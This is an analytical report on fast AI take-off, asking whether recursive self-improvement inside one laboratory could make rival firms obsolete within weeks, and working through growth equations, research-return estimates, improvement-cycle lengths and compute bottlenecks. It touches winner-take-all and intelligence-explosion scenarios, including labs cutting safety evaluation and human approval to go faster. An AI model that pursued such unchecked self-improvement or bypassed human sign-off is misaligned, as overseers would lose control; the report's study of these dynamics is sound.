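# Fast AI take-off inside one firm or one field, and whether it could make other firms obsolete within weeks

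## What a take-off inside one firm or one field means

An AI take-off is a period in which AI capability, or its effect on the world, grows much faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit what Good left implicit, that the process has to repeat, with each system building a successor that is also better than itself at AI research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do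 nearly all the work.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. For example, if each new system did twice as much research per month as the last, but each improvement took three times as much research to find, every step would take 1.5 times as long as the one before. Progress would slow even though machines did all the work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over the risks and timing of such an explosion, and over whether one is possible.

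Even if Good was right, his argument does not settle who owns the machine, or whether a competitor can build one a month later.

### Speed, spread and effect

People who argue about take-off often treat three questions as one: how fast capability grows, how many organisations have it, and how soon it changes the economy. These can vary independently. Capability could grow rapidly at every large laboratory at the same time, leaving no gap between them. One laboratory could also get far ahead because its rivals had stalled, even if its own progress never sped up. In either case, there might be no noticeable effect on ordinary work such as accounting for years.

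Writers also differ over how to measure the speed of a take-off. Some measure the time from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. Others track the growth of world output, so by their measure a laboratory could make major advances in private before a take-off had begun.

A capability take-off is fast growth in what AI systems can do, while an impact take-off is fast growth in the changes they cause. An AI system that could handle a fifth of the work in an insurance office adds to capability as soon as it exists, but it has an impact only once an insurer uses it. First, the insurer has to satisfy a regulator, win over staff who may have good reason to resist, and rework procedures that assume one person knows the whole file.

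Cunningham and colleagues make the same separation in their model, with one relationship for how capability grows and another for how capability turns into economic output. They also apply it to AI research itself. They call research "automatable" when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers and at equal cost, even if people still do the research because of regulation or slow adoption.

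The economic impact of an AI system will usually lag behind its capability, and the lag is probably shortest in AI research itself. A laboratory that uses its own model on its own code needs no outside customer and faces little regulation of that use. It may even prefer to keep its best system internal at first, using it to speed up work on the next one, and to sell it later. Customers would then get several generations of progress in one release. This is the most plausible way for a sudden shock to hit a market that looks calm, so slow change in the economy is weak evidence about progress inside a laboratory.

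### The two confined forms

In a firm-confined take-off, a single organisation's AI moves far ahead of everyone else's. The literature usually calls this "local", a term that goes back to a long dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory begins the year three months ahead of its nearest rival. In February, its AI systems take over most of its research. Its public product does not change after spring, but by August it has a model that can plan and finish a year-long engineering project. The best model anyone else has still loses track of such a project after a week.

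In a field-confined take-off, AI improves rapidly at one kind of work without matching gains elsewhere. Suppose that within a year the models of six laboratories all become able to prove almost any theorem a professional mathematician could prove, but get no better at settling insurance claims or running warehouses. Mathematics would change radically, but no laboratory would gain on another, and most firms would be unaffected.

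The two forms can overlap, most importantly in AI research, which is itself a field. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help to find better algorithms from the "broad" capabilities that most economically valuable work requires. A feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. A laboratory could therefore get far ahead at making models more efficient without having much more to offer an airline or a law firm. Narrowness can also limit the loop itself, if AI becomes excellent at some kinds of optimisation but stays poor at other kinds of algorithmic improvement.

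### Constant and shrinking doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage over equal periods, so its doubling time stays constant. If it starts at A₀ and doubles every D years, its level after t years is A₀ × 2^(t/D). In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter over time.

The most extreme simple case is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and faster computers make the AI researchers faster. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The table compares this schedule with ordinary exponential growth that also begins with a two-year doubling. It also includes a rival that follows the leader's path three months behind and learns nothing from the leader.

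| Leader's level (start = 1) | Constant doubling time: year reached | Leader's level ÷ rival's | Halving doubling time: year reached | Leader's level ÷ rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.09 | 2 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.09 | 3 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.09 | 3.75 | 2.00 |
| 32 | 10 | 1.09 | 3.88 | 2.83 |
| 64 | 12 | 1.09 | 3.94 | 4.76 |

Under the constant schedule, the leader stays 9 per cent ahead forever. Exponential growth does not by itself widen the leader's percentage lead, nor does it mean that large changes happen within weeks, because that depends on the doubling time. Under the halving schedule, the same three-month delay leaves the rival with about a fifth of the leader's level by the last row, and the final doubling takes 23 days. This arithmetic underlies Ord's warning that RSI could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival only a few months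 behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Taken literally, Solomonoff's schedule reaches infinity at the end of year four. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would happen, and expects something to intervene first. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. This would be true of a measure that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on. Its doubling time would fall from about seven months to under three by the third month.

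Progress can also speed up without any change in the shape of the curve. Ord's example is a process that runs ten times faster than people alone could manage, which would pack a decade of progress into each year. A milder version may already exist. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the pace halves the doubling time once, but the right-hand side of the table requires repeated halvings. A single comparison between two periods cannot show whether the increase was a one-off step or the start of such a series.

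Outsiders may not see even a jump in a firm's AI capabilities. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for acceleration became much harder to dismiss once METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

### What the two common measures track

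Figures for capability growth mostly rest on two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes for each model from results on 41 benchmarks (standard tests). METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases it on more than a hundred software tasks.

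Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. Three weeks of progress lengthens the horizon by about 7 per cent if it doubles every seven months, or about 13 per cent if it doubles every four, and neither gain looks large enough to make a competitor obsolete.

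The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. A claim that AI is growing faster than exponentially therefore needs to specify its units. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the ECI corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. A model line that gained a steady fifteen points a year would follow a straight line on the ECI and, if the correspondence held, an exponential with three doublings a year on METR's measure. Ord makes the same point with chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

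Both measures also rely on tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capability varies greatly from one type of task to another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that AI manages much shorter tasks on real work inside those companies than the benchmark trend would suggest. If he is right, a firm with a dramatic lead on either measure could have a considerably smaller lead in what it can do for customers.

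The ECI can also miss gains confined to one field, because a highly specialised model can get a low overall score while being very capable in its own domain. This is one reason to look at the separate indices that Epoch AI computes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Time horizons, by contrast, can overstate what a system can do. As Ord notes, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system completes the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, and such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

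### The claims behind "obsolete within weeks"

In this report, a firm is obsolete when it can no longer sell its product at a price that covers its cost, though it may have money in the bank and stay open for years. We count the weeks from the day the stronger system goes on sale. Counting from the day the laboratory first had it would make the claim even harder to satisfy. A take-off inside one firm can make other firms obsolete within weeks only if all of the following hold.

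1. The loop compounds. Better AI has to speed up AI research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.
2. The cycle is short. A loop that compounds strongly but takes a year to go round cannot produce a surprise in a month.
3. Rivals cannot follow. They must fail to copy the advance, to discover it for themselves, or to buy access to something nearly as good.
4. The capability fits the market that the other firms serve. A laboratory that leads the world in proving theorems is no threat to a payroll company.
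5. Customers switch in time. They have to learn that the new product exists, trust it, get out of their contracts and move their work across before the old supplier can respond.

Each claim could be true even if the next one is false, and the outcome would still be worrying whichever one is false. If only the last claim is false, the other firms lose their market over several years, which is bad for them but common in economic history. If the fourth is false, the laboratory may have a large scientific lead but no new customers.

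If each of the five claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the whole scenario has about a 33 per cent chance. But they are probably not independent. A loop strong enough to double capability every few weeks would also make a three-month lead very hard to close, so the first three claims tend to be true or false together. The fifth depends much less on the others. A hospital's software contract, for example, could have two years left to run whichever laboratory is ahead.

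## How AI research speeds up AI research inside one laboratory

Economists have a standard equation for testing the first of the five claims, that the research loop compounds. Most recent estimates of whether an intelligence explosion is possible come from that equation or a close variant.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, enough to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. One copy finds a change to the model's design that halves the computing power needed to train and run it. The laboratory can now run 20,000 copies of the same researcher, or train a larger, more capable model and run about as many copies as before. Either way, the same chips now run a stronger workforce that can look for the next improvement.

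AI can speed up AI research by improving the software that AI runs on, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the software feedback loop. "Software" here means nearly everything except the chips, including the model's structure, training method and data, and the programs that let it use tools or work with copies of itself. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson study this loop with hardware held constant, since new chips take a long time to design and manufacture. They argue that once AI can do all the work of AI research, a laboratory could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says today's models already work at about ten times human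 speed. Because they also work through nights and weekends, he expects each one to do roughly 50 times as much per week as a person.

Such a jump in the workforce would cause a one-time increase in the pace of research. Whether the pace then keeps rising depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, written A. It is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when training an equally capable model takes half as much computing power. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A therefore doubled about every nine months, and people did most of the research behind those gains.

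### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. With a constant d that sets the scale, it reads:

dA/dt = d × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast efficiency rises, and L is the amount of research labour. Most of the disagreement is about the values of the two exponents.

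The first, λ (lambda), allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same thing or wait for each other's results. Copies of one model may be especially prone to duplicating work, since they are likely to have the same ideas and blind spots. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from experiments with groups of agents that extra agents help a laboratory get through many problems quickly but add much less when the problem is harder. *Lossy self-improvement* likewise expects more loss and repetition as a laboratory adds agents and computing power. If so, λ could be low for a large number of agents. A low λ would matter less for a laboratory that used its gains to build a better researcher, one that could tell in advance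 that an experiment would fail.

The second exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, d × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is zero, a fixed team can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the same team's growth rate halves by the time efficiency quadruples. Economists who studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors found that steady growth took ever more research effort, which means β was above zero.

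Now let AI do all of the research. The research labour is then the computing power C that the laboratory gives to its AI researchers, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = d × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = d × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the ratio λ/β determines how the growth rate changes. If the ratio is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates without more chips or people. If it equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

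Many papers use the letter r for a quantity of this kind, but not always with the same meaning. It may be the ratio λ/β in one paper, a different measure of research returns in another, and a plain growth rate in a third. Two published values of r are directly comparable only if both papers define it the same way.

### How long a run above the threshold takes

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7 per cent less time. The lengths of all the doublings add up to a finite total, 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−0.1)), or about 15 times the length of the first. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

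| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 52% longer | never ends |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | the same | never ends |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 3% shorter | 29 × the first doubling |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 15 × the first doubling |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 5 × the first doubling |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 50% shorter | 2 × the first doubling |

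The last row is Solomonoff's schedule from the previous section. It requires that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that ideas never get harder to find.

If the first doubling takes six months, the laboratory with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 needs ten doublings, or almost four years, to double its initial rate of improvement. Its doubling time falls to three weeks only after more than six and a half years, when efficiency has risen about two-billion-fold. After seven and a half years, the equation, like Solomonoff's schedule, reaches infinity.

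Even past the threshold, a take-off within weeks needs a large gap between λ and β, or a first doubling that is already very short, perhaps because the laboratory has just gone from a thousand human researchers to the equivalent of a million. Whether a doubling can be that short depends on how long it takes to run experiments and train a new model.

An earlier forecast by Tom Davidson had a similarly wide range. According to a summary in *the ai explosion might never happen*, his median estimate was 2.9 years between AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. In his forecast too, the loop in which better software leads to more software research could either speed up or die away.

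Another weakness of the equation is that it treats research as one activity with constant exponents. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the computing power needed from 100 units to 55, and even an infinite improvement would cut it only to 50. The loop can therefore be above the threshold for a while and then stall on the part that AI cannot improve, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Progress also stalls when an algorithm approaches its maximum efficiency. For example, code that already gets half of the theoretical maximum performance out of a chip can at most double its efficiency.

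### Estimates of the returns to AI research

No laboratory has yet run for years without human researchers, so estimates of λ/β come from the record of what people achieved. When efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the two exponents must have been in balance: λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

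For example, if efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, λ/β would be 2.

Eth and Davidson apply this reasoning to several areas of machine learning and computer science. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the computing power needed to run a leading system at a given accuracy fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort. That would put λ/β above one, and they think the first fully automated laboratory could produce dramatically better systems within months.

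Progress can accelerate under a weaker condition when AI does the research. Without AI researchers, the only feedback is that existing ideas help people to find new ones, and acceleration requires β to be below zero. With AI researchers, β only has to be smaller than λ, which can easily be true in a field where β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson and the survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, for the finding that past progress in software and AI would not have sustained itself. That finding is about progress without AI researchers, so it doesn't rule out acceleration with them.

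For the same reason, showing that ideas are getting harder to find does not settle much. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That is evidence that β is above zero, and it makes an explosion less likely, but we would still need to know how β compares with λ.

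The weakest part of the historical method is its measure of effort. Laboratories hired more people, but they also bought far more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If those experiments produced much of the progress, counting researchers attributes too much of it to people, and λ/β comes out too high. The method also gives only the ratio, and two laboratories with the same ratio can accelerate at quite different speeds, as the table's two rows with a ratio of 1.2 show.

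In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement that the substitution L = C × A combines. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research, while more efficient AI gets more done per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. In Tadepalli's model, both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. For instance, a million AI programmers would not help much if people still had to choose every experiment, and an AI that could do every task would not help much if the laboratory had only enough computing power to run ten copies.

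Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and that efficiency is improving at close to the minimum rate needed. In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of cases. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. I would not read the 49 per cent as a forecast, because it depends on the model being right. It is better evidence that we cannot tell from current data whether acceleration would sustain itself.

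*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, generalises the threshold to several kinds of progress that feed each other. In Cunningham and colleagues' presentation of the model, a matrix (a table of numbers) records how strongly a rise in each input speeds up the growth of every other. Acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above one.

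Suppose, as a made-up example, that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 per cent and chip research by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6 per cent and software research by 0.5 per cent. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below the threshold of one. But if both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is above the threshold. An estimate for software alone can therefore understate the loop as a whole, although loops that run through chip factories or a laboratory's revenue are likely to be slower.

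### From one ECI point to the next

So far, AI has done either none of the research or all of it. In 2026 it does some of it, mostly as an assistant to people, and this is the case that Cunningham and colleagues try to measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another:

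return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term, the return to research, is how much efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises, and it corresponds to λ/β. The second is how much research effort a more capable AI adds. The third is how much a gain in efficiency increases capability. When research is fully automated, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency is equivalent to 1 per cent more researchers. The product of the second and third terms is therefore one, and the condition reduces to λ/β > 1.

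For the return to research, they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and assume that research effort, which includes staff and computing power, has also tripled each year, giving a value of 1. For the third term, they use the relationship between training computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its slope is about 6.5, so a 15 per cent gain in efficiency is worth about one ECI point. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each ECI point.

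If a model that scores one ECI point higher raises a laboratory's research effort by 15 per cent, efficiency eventually rises by about 15 per cent. That adds another ECI point, and the process can repeat. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, less than the 15 per cent needed. At that rate, one ECI point would lead to a further 0.56 of a point, then 0.32,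 and so on, until the process died out at a total of about 2.3 points, including the original one.

The comparison is "back-of-the-envelope", in the paper's own words, and several of its inputs could change the answer.

- **The rate of efficiency progress.** One newer estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year, not threefold. If everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent estimate passes it. Research effort has probably been growing faster too, however, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.
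- **The even spread over 16 points.** The paper expects the effect of each point to be rising. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.25 times as productive and the last eight made it 3.2 times as productive. The total would still be fourfold, but the latest points would be worth about 15 per cent each, roughly the threshold.
- **The fourfold figure itself.** Staff supplied it by their own estimate, and the paper considers it very likely to be too high.
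- **The link between efficiency and capability.** The slope of 6.5 comes from models that used more computing power, and the calculation assumes that better algorithms help by the same amount. Some algorithmic improvements pay off mainly in very large training runs, and a laboratory that had stopped adding chips would get less from them.

I think the second of these matters most, because an average over about 18 months is a poor guide to a quantity that may be changing quickly. The loop could cross the threshold while the average was still below it. The paper concludes that there was no self-sustaining acceleration over the period it covers, but does not rule it out in the near future.

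### Why Naam finds a larger shortfall

If the 9 per cent estimate is right, the loop would have to become about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the figure at roughly 5 to 10 times. These estimates seem to disagree seriously, especially as Naam links his chart of the loop's strength to the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

Different assumptions about how much AI speeds up research can explain much of the gap. If the other two terms keep the values above and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, each ECI point adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Over 16 points, that makes research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. Naam favours a low figure. He cites OpenAI's internal records, in which AI working without help reached an 80 per cent success rate only on research tasks that would take a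 person about 15 minutes, and argues that research has diminishing returns at every step.

One shortfall can be turned into the other in at least two ways without changing the model. The first is to replace the Anthropic survey with a broader one from METR, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite. Technical workers in that survey estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the loop would have to become 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong.

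The second is to accept the fourfold speed-up but apply it only to people's work. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a faster programmer does not make an experiment finish sooner. One estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research matches its share of the cost, making that labour four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 1.6 times, and the loop would have to become about 5.3 times as strong. I think some version of this large correction is right, so the 1.8 figure is better treated as a lower bound for the period it covers, given the paper's other inputs, than as a central estimate.

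Later evidence makes Naam's figure look too pessimistic. In this model, a loop below the threshold of s = 1 multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the loop's strength. Naam's figure of 5 to 10 times too weak means a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. More than a month after Naam's article, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a central estimate of 1.9 times. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that share was. Together these figures imply that AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4. Applying the same share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a strength of about 0.2 to 0.6.

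The formula assumes that the loop is below the threshold, so this calculation cannot rule out that it is already above it. One way to test this would be to hold the laboratory's staff and chips constant and see whether progress kept speeding up, but Anthropic has not run that experiment. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, critics of the METR study point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

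## How short the cycle of improvement can become

A laboratory could pass the threshold on research returns and still improve slowly if it took a year to turn each gain into a better AI researcher. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He uses it for the length of one cycle, from an AI system to the successor it helped to build.

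### The steps of one cycle

To build a successor, a laboratory needs an idea, code to try it out, experiments, a training run, an evaluation and an internal release, after which the new model can start doing research. The table divides a 360-day cycle among these steps. It then shows the cycle under the assumption that AI researchers think and write code 100 times as fast as people, and choose experiments well enough to cut the time spent on them to a third.

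| Step | Days with human researchers | Days with AI researchers | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 60 | 0.6 | Thinking speed |
| Code | 90 | 0.9 | Thinking speed |
| Experiments | 75 | 25 | Chips |
| Training run | 90 | 90 | Chips and the efficiency of training |
| Evaluation | 30 | 10 | Length of the tests, human judgement |
| Internal release | 15 | 5 | Security checks, human approval |
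| Whole cycle | 360 | about 132 | |

The numbers in this example are made up, except for the length of the training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put that at about three months for a leading model. The whole cycle becomes only 2.7 times faster, and the training run's share of it rises from a quarter to two-thirds.

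The steps that stay slow limit how much faster the whole cycle can run. If 90 per cent of a cycle runs 100 times faster and 10 per cent does not change, the new cycle takes 0.9 ÷ 100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of the old time. The whole cycle is then about 9 times faster, and one that took a year takes 40 days. Making the fast part 1,000 times faster would raise the overall gain only to 9.9 times, and no further speed-up of that part could raise it above 10. To cut the cycle from a year to three weeks, a laboratory would have to get the steps that AI cannot speed up to take less than three weeks in total, which is under 6 per cent of the original cycle.

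Laboratories can overlap some of these steps. One with enough chips could start a three-month training run every week and release a new model every week. But each model would depend on ideas that were at least three months old, so a gain would still take just as long to feed back into research.

Evaluation is the easiest step to cut, because a laboratory can do less of it. Forecasts of very fast progress often assume that people never pause to understand a new system, check its safety or assess the legal risk. A careful laboratory would find evaluation harder to shorten as its models improved. It can test a model on a one-hour task in an afternoon, but testing whether the model can manage a long project may take as long as the project itself.

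### Small weekly gains and large quarterly ones

Suppose one laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency every three months, while another improves its efficiency by 10 per cent every week. After a year, the first is 2⁴ = 16 times as efficient as when it started, and the second is 1.1⁵² = about 142 times as efficient. To keep up with the second, the first would have to multiply its efficiency by about 3.5 every quarter.

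Still, even the second laboratory doesn't change much within weeks. In three weeks it becomes 33 per cent more efficient, which is worth about two ECI points at the previous section's rough rate of one point for each 15 per cent gain in efficiency. The full year's 142-fold gain is worth about 35 points, or a little under two and a half years of progress at 15 points a year. That would be remarkable, but a competitor would have months to notice it.

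### Ord's condition for reaching infinity

The equations in the previous section treat improvement as continuous, so that each gain speeds up research as soon as it exists. Ord instead has the process move in steps. Let Aₙ be capability after n cycles, and Tₙ the length of the nth cycle. He proves that capability reaches infinity by some finite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote, if and only if two conditions hold:

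1. The cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. The gains (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂) + … add up to infinity.

Each cycle of improvement adds a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinite capability takes infinitely many cycles. These can all finish before a fixed date only if they get shorter fast enough. If the length of a cycle is constant, or never falls below some minimum, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much each cycle adds.

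The length of each improvement cycle can shrink towards zero without infinitely many cycles fitting into a finite time. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. After five years, the laboratory has completed 82 cycles and the next takes about four days. But the total time grows without limit as cycles are added, so the laboratory never completes infinitely many. If each cycle instead took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years.

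Ord compares two cases to show that exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. In the first, the cycle lengths fall as 1/n, as in the five-year example, and each cycle multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the cycle lengths fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to capability. Capability reaches infinity only in the second case.

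However, the first grows far faster on any timescale a business would care about. If its first cycle takes one year, its capability rises from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second takes about a century to reach infinity. Ord's theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust models that reach infinity on a particular date, but it does not show that progress would be slow.

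The theorem also limits what anyone can infer from a measured return to research. A return above the threshold today is evidence for an explosion, but the outcome also depends on how far the generation time can fall. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, with separate figures for pretraining and for later training by reinforcement learning. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.)

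### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks the generation time probably has a minimum, because each kind of improvement needs some time that no amount of intelligence can remove. If each cycle multiplies capability by about the same factor, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and the doubling time is constant.
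2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, so cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The cycles are as short as they can be, and growth is steady again but much faster.
4. **Levelling off.** Capability approaches a ceiling set by the chips, the training data, the type of algorithm or some weakness in the system that started the process.

For example, suppose every cycle doubles capability, and the cycle shrinks from 12 months to a minimum of one. Annual growth rises from 2 times to 4,096 times. A rival that follows the same path three months behind would have 84 per cent of the leader's capability while cycles last 12 months. Its share would fall to an eighth once cycles have settled at one month, and then stay there. The size of the gap therefore depends on the minimum cycle length and on how much capability each cycle adds.

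### Whether AI labour can replace chips

A laboratory can copy AI researchers much faster than it can buy chips for their experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers a laboratory that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This laboratory would have 900 times as much research labour but the same computing power for experiments.

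The benefit of extra labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up, however much labour the laboratory adds. The table shows how much a 900-fold increase in labour raises total research effort, if labour and chips start with equal weight and nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

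| σ | Total research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 30 times |
| 2.58 | about 300 times |

The first and last rows correspond to the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one firm in one year, and the data include staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used for training.

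If firms can easily replace researchers with chips, they should buy many more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to wages. In the first specification, each 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing power went with about 2.6 per cent more computing power per researcher, so σ is 2.58.

The second specification counts the experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing power became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

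I put little weight on either estimate. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant throughout their data, so the data are very poor evidence about what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power in another way.

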